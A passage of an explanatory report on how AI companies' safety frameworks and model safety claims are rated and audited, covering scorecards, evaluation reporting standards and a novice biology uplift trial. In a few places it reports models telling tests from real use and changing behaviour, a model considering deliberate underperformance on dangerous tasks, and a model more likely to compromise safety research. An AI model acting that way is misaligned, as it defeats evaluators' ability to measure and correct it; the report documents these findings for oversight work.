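In the paper's first version, Google DeepMind was also the only company to score above zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and it scored 10%. Anthropic's failure to describe any such consultation is therefore normal for the industry.

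#### Describing safeguards and proving that they work

A few of SaferAI's criteria are about evidence, and companies score poorly on them. In the first version, the 12 companies averaged 32% for defining the safeguards on deployed models, but only 15% for proof that those safeguards are sufficient. For measures that control access to a model, such as protection against theft, the corresponding averages were 36% and 14%. No company scored above 25% for basing its thresholds on a worked-out account of how harm could happen.

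Companies are better at describing their planned safety measures than at showing that those measures will be enough. AI guidelines in medicine had a similar weakness, scoring much higher for clarity than for rigour.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that even these criteria rate only whether a framework contains commitments, not whether the commitments work or the company keeps them. They cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company can also be more careful than its written policy requires. So Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it controls a third of the risk, or that it is twice as safe as a company that scored 17%.

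The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, as SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 came third in the first version with 25%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. If SaferAI advised G42 to follow the practices it considers important, the framework would do well on criteria based on those practices, even without deliberate favouritism. An appraiser who had no part in writing G42's framework should rescore it.

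Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out the same month.

### Letter grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Safety frameworks are one of six domains in the Summer 2026 edition of its index, which has 37 indicators in total. The other domains are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

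The institute's staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a 35-question survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades for the domains within their expertise. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

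| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

No company earned an overall grade above C+. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The highest grade in that domain was a D+.

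The letter grades make small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* to a C in July 2026, but its score only moved from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 points short of a B-. One reviewer changing one grade could have altered either result.

Four of the nine companies have not published a safety framework: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- in that domain, which the Future of Life Institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, got an F. SaferAI avoids this problem by rating only published frameworks, but a company can stay out of its ranking by not publishing one.

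The index also gives companies credit for things that have little to do with how well they manage risk. One indicator under information sharing is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That position is reasonable, but a company could reject it and still run careful tests.

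Discretionary weights make it hard to interpret changes in grades over time. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though the company had dropped its main pause commitment in between, a decision the index recommends reversing. Readers can't tell whether the grade rose because reviewers thought improvements elsewhere in the policy outweighed this loss or because the panel had gained a new member.

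### Why raters disagree about Meta

Stein-Perlman (2025) ran a third set of ratings on a website called AI Lab Watch, which scored companies on what they were doing to make AI safer. Its results for Meta were very different from SaferAI's.

| Rating | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, safety framework | 21% | 20% |
| Stein-Perlman, company's actions | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, safety framework, December 2025 | D+ | C+ |
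| Future of Life Institute, safety framework, July 2026 | C- | C |

Much of the difference between the two percentages comes from what the raters examined. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and Meta's had some strong passages, including an explicit commitment to "stop development" of a model if the company couldn't reduce the risks enough and the best account of how harm might come about.

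AI Lab Watch scored companies on what they did. In July 2025, it gave Meta 0% both for planning for dangerous capabilities and for sharing information about risks, and it gave Google DeepMind 26% and 13%. Meta had a fairly good document but, in Stein-Perlman's judgment, did very little in these areas.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also graded frameworks. They used four indicators developed by SaferAI, and in December 2025 they still rated Google DeepMind a full letter grade above Meta.

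Weighting could explain a little of this. In the first version of SaferAI's paper, Meta scored higher for risk analysis (30% against 18%) and Google DeepMind scored higher for safeguards (27% against 20%), so a reviewer who cared most about safeguards would lean towards Google DeepMind. But even if safeguards counted three times as much as each other area, Google DeepMind would lead by only about one point, 22% to 21%. The panel probably read the same kind of material differently, or was influenced by what it knew about the companies' behaviour.

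#### Missing information on agreement

Medical appraisals usually include a figure for inter-rater agreement. None of these three ratings does.

In the SaferAI study, one researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The paper reports little substantial disagreement but gives no statistic. Reviewing a score is also easier than producing one independently, because the reviewer starts with a number.

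Stein-Perlman made the scorecard alone. When *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* announced an updated version, a reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. The question is fair, and Stein-Perlman partly concedes the point on the scorecard's site, writing, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The Future of Life Institute has several graders but publishes only their average, which hides disagreement among them. A company averages a C if four reviewers all give it a C, but also if two give it a B and two give it a D. Alaga and colleagues recommended that anyone who surveys experts with their rubric report how much the grades varied. The institute could publish the spread for each company without revealing who gave which grade.

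Without this information, it is hard to know which differences between scores are meaningful. SaferAI's weights give a rough idea of how much one judgment can change a total. In the first version, coverage of the risks described in the literature was worth 5% of the total. Raising a company's score on that criterion from 25% to 50% would add 1.25 points to its total, which is more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

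Some scores changed by 25 percentage points when Stelling and colleagues revised their paper. Microsoft's score for internal audit fell from 75% to 50%, and G42's fell from 50% to 25%. Anthropic's score for reporting risks to senior management and the board rose from 50% to 75%. The researchers apparently rated the same frameworks each time, so they seem to have changed their minds about how to score them.

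Many of these changes cancelled out. Anthropic's total went from 35% to 34%, and Meta's from 22% to 21%. Readers can therefore reasonably trust a large gap, such as the one between Anthropic and the median company. The order of companies a few points apart means very little, and so does a single criterion score.

This comparison probably understates the uncertainty because the same team did the scoring both times, and a separate team might interpret the whole scale differently. Mao and colleagues' trained appraisers initially agreed poorly in some domains, even with AGREE II and its manual. There is no reason to expect better agreement with newer scales for AI frameworks.

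#### Ratings that share their evidence

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second for their safety frameworks, but the two ratings are only partly independent. To rate frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. Its reviewers did the grading themselves, which adds some information, but they graded largely the same evidence on the same questions.

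The institute's reviewers might well miss any passage in a framework that SaferAI's staff missed, and neither rating will cover anything important that SaferAI's criteria leave out. The index's existential safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, with newer work added. Averaging the three ratings would therefore count some of the same information twice.

A separate team could provide a better check by collecting its own evidence from two or three frameworks and scoring them without seeing SaferAI's results. This would take much less work than rating the whole industry and would show how much the scores depend on who produces them.

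### Weaker commitments

Ratings can also show whether frameworks are improving. Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would encourage companies to compete on the quality of their frameworks. The record so far is mixed. xAI and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their study, and both lost points on several criteria.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
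|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It may give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold has no number, and the comparison is with "historical rates" |
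| Google DeepMind | It names three councils that oversee the framework | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | It has no rule about competitors' models | It may consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models |

The xAI versions date from February and August 2025. Google DeepMind's later version, published in September 2025, was weaker in some respects but added material on manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company. When OpenAI updated its first framework, it dropped a commitment to a programme for finding new categories of risk.

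By mid-2026 companies had retreated even from the most important promise in these documents, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the clearest case, since its original policy had explicitly committed it to pausing, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argues that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

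A change like this has little effect on a score built from many criteria. In SaferAI's scheme, the policy on pausing development counts for 3.25% of the total score. Anthropic scored 50% on it in the first version, so losing every point there would lower its overall score by only 1.6 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who could choose their own weights, argued that the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Fixed weights make scores easier to check, but here they hide a loss that many readers would consider the biggest in the document.

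Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, writing that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's policy, which still requires the company to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks and to delay in certain situations. It is more accurate for a tight race against careless competitors, where Anthropic no longer promises to stop.

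#### Rules that depend on competitors

Several companies now judge their risks partly by what other companies do. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a competitor's model could already enable the same one.

Such rules are sensible for a single company, since withholding a model may achieve little if similar dangerous help is already freely available elsewhere. But if every company follows the same rule, they could reach a level of risk that none of them would have accepted at the start. Suppose, hypothetically, that two companies each allow themselves to release a model that is 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, the risk would be about 2.6 times its original level, although neither company had ever added more than 10% at a time.

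Stelling and colleagues note a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Anthropic made a similar case in the detailed explanation it published with its new policy. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies had learned something or wanted more freedom. They also caution that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice.

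In place of their old promises, companies have offered some support for slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed this option, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. A pause would directly address the problem of competition, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on terms that others could verify. None of the three committed to pausing first, and their proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

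## Audits of the safety claims in model reports

A company with a safety framework still has to judge how dangerous each new model is. It publishes these judgments in a model report, usually alongside many pages of test results. Researchers have begun to audit these reports claim by claim, and often find that a company has left out information readers need to check its conclusion. A claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true, so these audits indicate the quality of the published evidence, not how safe the models are.

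### How a claim audit works

An auditor first picks out a safety claim, which takes care because many sentences in a model report only describe results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. "The model refused 94% of harmful requests" is descriptive. It becomes part of a safety claim when the company uses it to argue that the model's safeguards are adequate.

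Next, the auditor looks for the evidence behind the claim. For a claim about refusals, Vishwarupe and colleagues would want to see the requests, the rules for judging the answers, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model.

The auditor then asks whether a reader could check this evidence and whether it would support the conclusion if it were accurate. These questions can have different answers. Here is how they might apply to a hypothetical claim that a company's filter blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons:

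| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The filter blocked 99% of requests in a thorough test, which the company describes in enough detail for others to repeat | Checkable and supported |
| The company reports the same 99% but doesn't describe the requests | Unverifiable from public documents |
| The company describes the test in full, but its testers never tried to disguise a request | Checkable but unsupported |
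| Outside testers got past the filter half the time | Contradicted, and probably false |

The auditor has a reason to call the claim false only in the last case. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, notes that model reports don't verify a model's safety by themselves. They are useful because they give outsiders specific claims to inspect.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original, performs about as well as that original. The researchers fixed their rules and their list of 17 claims before reaching any verdicts, so they couldn't choose claims to suit a conclusion. When they later reread every source in full, they found that one of their quotations appeared nowhere in the original document and had been composed from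 a table cell.

### How many claims pass

Two workshop studies from 2026 counted how many claims pass checks like these. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with the OECD's policy work to rate 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs many models through the same benchmarks.

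| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

So only about a quarter of the safety claims were well supported, and slightly more than that were unsubstantiated.

The overall figure is probably more uncertain than Mahule's range of 33.5% to 42.8%. That range is almost exactly what one would get by treating all 412 claims as independent, but each document supplied four or five claims on average, and a developer who is careless about one claim may well be careless about others. In the extreme case, if every claim in a document got the same rating, the range would be about 28% to 48%.

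The safety figures are even less certain. The smallest sample that could produce both percentages is 57 claims, with 15 well supported and 16 unsubstantiated. If the sample was that small, the margin of error on the 26.3% of claims that were well supported would be about 11 percentage points either way. Anyone can post a model card on Hugging Face, so these figures may not apply to the largest AI companies.

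In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 frontier model developers to see whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. By a custom six-field rubric, only 13 (21%) could be validated this way. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and a lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran them.

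The two studies used different standards, so the drop from 38.1% to 21% is not evidence that frontier developers are worse. Also, some of the claims in Chaudhury's study were about performance or reliability rather than safety.

Only the abstracts of the two studies are available, and neither includes the full rubric, the list of claims or a figure for inter-rater agreement. By the standard Chaudhury applies to AI companies, the main results of both studies can't be verified yet, though they may still be correct.

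#### An example of ambiguous wording

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 words its claim about the risk from misaligned behaviour in two ways, so an auditor has to decide which one to assess. Anthropic rates this risk as "low" in the executive summary, but concludes in the section on risk that the risk of significant harm from such behaviour "remains very low".

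Anthropic raised its rating to "low" for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, but a reader who compared that rating only with the executive summary would miss the change.

#### Complete reports and well-supported claims

Measuring whether a developer covers a topic is much easier than measuring whether it supports a claim. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models vote on how completely developers documented 50 AI models, at a total cost of less than $3. Safety topics had some of the biggest gaps. Documentation of deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, and developers lost 148 of the 200 available points.

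Several large companies, including xAI, scored about 80% overall under Mamirov and colleagues' method, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F. The method is useful for finding missing topics, but it can't replace a claim audit, because a company can cover every topic and still make claims that its results don't support.

### Strong test results and reassuring conclusions

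In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) analysed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about dangerous-capability evaluations. The companies reported many high scores but seldom explained why a model with such scores was safe.

In its April 2025 model report for o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That ability would have put o3 over OpenAI's "High" risk threshold, so the claim to audit is that o3 didn't yet have it.

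The evidence came from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

Taken at face value, these results count against the claim. They would support it only with an extra premise, such as that a model can answer experts' questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. This premise is plausible, because novices also have to obtain materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong, and a written test may cover little of that.

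But OpenAI didn't state any such premise or give evidence for it, and it didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. The report therefore didn't support the claim, though o3 may in fact have been below the threshold.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's analysis defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out long-term memory and continuous learning, which matter a lot in real work. Companies that believe this should say so, because if the tests are a poor guide to real ability, a low score wouldn't be very reassuring either.

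The analysis found similar gaps elsewhere:

| Claim | Published results | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks dangerous abilities in this area of weapons | Six multiple-choice tests | A comparison with human experts, and the results that would change its mind |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 is below its thresholds for biological weapons | Many test scores, some with thresholds | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests mattered most |
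| OpenAI: its models don't do well enough at professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous | A score of 70% on such challenges for its Deep Research system | The score that would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind: its models lack dangerous hacking abilities | Fairly low scores | The thresholds |

The last row is the most favourable to a company, since the results did point towards the conclusion.

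A change in how a company interprets a test can also go unexplained. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said one set of biology tests had become so easy that they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic didn't repeat this warning for Claude 4 and said only that the models were below the threshold. An auditor who read only the newer report could easily have given that result too much weight.

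### Why weak testing understates risk

Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Testers can give the model tools, let it reason step by step, improve the instructions, allow more attempts or train it further for the task. They may also need a version without safety training, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly even if it knows a lot about them.

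Poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable. A high score shows that the model can do the task, unless it had already seen the answers, but a low score might only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Poor elicitation is therefore a much bigger problem for a claim that a model is safe than for a claim that it is dangerous.

Meta once concluded from low scores on its own tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Other researchers then let a model reason step by step and use tools, and performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model had dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was probably right, even though its evidence didn't support it.

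In another case, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The newer model scored 0.24 and the older one 0.21. But METR had already got the older model to score 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two organisations' results for the older model was ten times the apparent improvement between models. Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why.

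The number of attempts allowed also affects a model's score. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind's only score for AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

Whether extra attempts should count depends on the threat. A programmer can run ten pieces of code and keep the one that works, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no safe way to tell which is correct. Anthropic once allowed ten attempts partly because developers could probably train a model that passes a task 10% of the time to pass it much more often.

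Better instructions and tools won't solve every problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic disclosed in its June 2026 report that a version of its model with safeguards removed considered refusing or underperforming in a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. The company thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

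### A reporting standard for dangerous-capability evaluations

Some of these gaps would be easy to close if companies knew what to report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and other organisations. Like the RIGHT checklist in medicine, it covers only what a report should include, so a company could fully meet the standard with a very poor test if the report let readers see that the test was poor.

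STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, its safeguards, and how testers drew out its best performance |
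| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. Information counts only if it is in the report. This is stricter than AGREE II, whose appraisers also look at companion documents, but readers don't have to search another paper for a human baseline.

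McCaslin and colleagues provide sample answers, one of which states in advance how to interpret a test result, as OpenAI did not do for o3. In it, an imaginary company says that a score below 60%, the level of a novice with a science degree, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. The test is multiple choice and therefore easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it probably couldn't help much in a laboratory. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing.

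#### How three companies compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three model reports from that spring with STREAM. They scored each test separately because a company may describe one test much better than another.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
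| OpenAI o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |
| The best reporting found anywhere, criterion by criterion | 16 of 23 |

The totals vary because some criteria apply only to certain tests. For instance, a multiple-choice test doesn't need information about graders.

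As with safety frameworks, companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it. But no report met any of seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion.

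Leaving out a baseline can hide a worrying result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

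A small change to a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which a model must choose one correct answer. The test's developers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The tie OpenAI reported may have reflected the limits of the easier version.

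For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and then all three discussed the differences. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment before settling the results. However, all three had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had written their reports before it existed. The researchers also acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree with some of their scores.

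The sample is small and dated, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. But Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which the average company scored 40 out of 100 and leading developers had lost 9 points in a year. Both could be right, because the index covers much more than chemical and biological tests.

### When safety depends on safeguards

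AI companies changed their safety claims during 2025. In May, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities. By late August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said similar things about their most powerful models. The companies now argued that safeguards would stop extremists from getting help from these models, rather than that the models were too weak to provide it.

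This argument needs different evidence. A company has to show that its filters stop dangerous answers even when people try to get around them, and that the filters are on wherever the public can use the model. It also has to show that outsiders can't steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief could run the model without filters.

The evidence was uneven at first. Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and published tests of how well the filters resisted attack. Google DeepMind revealed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. OpenAI didn't say which kinds of attackers it could stop from stealing model weights, and Anthropic's claim about theft didn't cover employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

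The change also affects how much companies say about the models themselves. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known types of weapon. It says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when safeguards keep the risk low, because that question is then "less load-bearing".

Assuming the worst about a model and adding protections is sensible, but readers still need good evidence about its abilities, because the damage if those protections fail depends on what the model can do.

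For the more serious threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic still relied partly on the model's limited abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts required, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Its overall rating was still "low", with significant uncertainty. These disclosures help auditors, but they would also need to know what Anthropic means by "low".

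#### Simula's review of Anthropic's report

In July 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed the same report and compared it with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed the documentation and didn't test the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, on very large amounts of computing power, or on settings that aren't available to the public. Simula found similar practices at other companies. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (when a model has seen test answers during training).

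Outsiders also had trouble testing the models. Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards complicated testing. When the safeguards detected a sensitive topic, the model either refused or handed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and testers had to decide whether to count those answers. By the time Simula published its review, Anthropic had shut down both models because of a US export control directive.

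Simula's strongest criticism is that Anthropic's report gave a reassuring summary despite recording declines in safety. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in its report but left it out of the executive summary, which described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The finding belonged in the summary whatever the underlying rates were, but readers also need those rates, because a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

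The criticism is weaker on self-harm, because Anthropic did mention in the summary that the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse. It added that it had largely dealt with the problem by changing the standing instructions for its Claude app, but that change wouldn't automatically protect people who use the model through other companies' products.

Simula also objects to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. The objection seems to refer to the original report of 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic revised the report to say that the safeguard now switches to an Opus model and that its apps notify users when this happens. An auditor should therefore record which version of a report they read.

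### Secrecy and missing evidence

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. A detailed biology test could give an attacker useful information, and a full account of how testers got past a filter could help others do the same. Publishing a whole test may also ruin it, because future models could learn the answers during training. Some elicitation methods are commercially valuable. Staff also often write model reports to tight deadlines, and may leave out harmless details because nobody asked for them.

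Companies can deal with some of these problems by redacting only the dangerous parts of test questions. In 2024, OpenAI published questions with sensitive details removed. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing at least one question per test this way, which would show readers what the test is like with little risk of contamination.

When redaction isn't enough, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company share the details with an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that organisation's statement about them. A company that does this loses no marks under STREAM. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they don't have to rely entirely on the company's word.

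As a reason for caution, McCaslin and colleagues mention that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

An outside evaluation is useful only if readers know how it was done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that model reports frequently mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods. One response is a proposal for "audit cards", which would record evaluators' access to a model and their conflicts of interest.

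Vishwarupe and colleagues would also limit what researchers can claim when they keep evidence secret. They propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference:

- Authors who publish everything needed to repeat a test could make claims of ordinary strength.
- Authors who show sensitive material only to confidential reviewers could make strong but qualified claims.
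- Authors who can't show it even to them could mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

This seems fair, since even justified secrecy can leave readers with less evidence. But a conference can enforce such a rule only for the papers it accepts, and companies publish most model reports themselves.

Security concerns can't explain all the missing information. Human experts' scores on several of Google DeepMind's tests were already public. A company could also give an example of results that would have changed its conclusion without revealing any test questions.

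## GRADE tried on one safety claim

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its o3 model could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, although its published tests did little to support this. That year, two research teams gave o3 and similar models to novices and compared their results with those of novices who had only the internet. With these studies, we can try GRADE on a more general version of OpenAI's claim, that access to a given model does not much help novices with hazardous biological work.

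The ratings here are illustrative. They are one interpretation of a few studies, made without a systematic review, so they don't meet the GRADE Working Group's conditions for an official rating.

### Turning the claim into a question

The claim is too vague to rate as it stands. The table lists the population, intervention, comparison and outcome for the claim and for the main laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

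| | The claim | The trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with little training who want to cause harm | 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience |
| Intervention | Access to a particular model, used as an attacker would use it | Access to a choice of mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, plus the internet |
| Comparison | The internet without AI | The internet with AI tools blocked |
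| Outcome | Completing work that could lead to mass harm | Completing harmless tasks that resemble part of that work, within eight weeks |

How much risk a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, for example, uses a world with the best models of 2023 as its baseline. A company that compared its model with those already on the market would find less additional risk.

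The word "much" also needs a number. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) advise raters to consider how large an effect must be to matter, then rate their certainty that the true effect is above or below that threshold. In medicine, the threshold is the smallest change that patients would consider important. Here it should reflect the values of the general public, whom AI companies have rarely consulted. The examples below use an arbitrary threshold of 5 percentage points, or 50 extra successes per 1,000 novices. A different threshold could change the rating.

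### What happened when novices used AI

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. They then worked independently in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The researchers turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help novices, not how well the safeguards worked.

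The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the core task that most people completed, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend. But the 21 steps aren't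 independent evidence, because people who get through the early steps of a task are more likely to reach the later ones.

A study of computer-based work found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

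The paper says that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the proportion of correct answers. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right about 3.4 times as often, which is still a large difference.

### Not significant doesn't mean no effect

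It would be easy to summarise the laboratory trial as "AI made no difference". The confidence interval shows why that is too strong.

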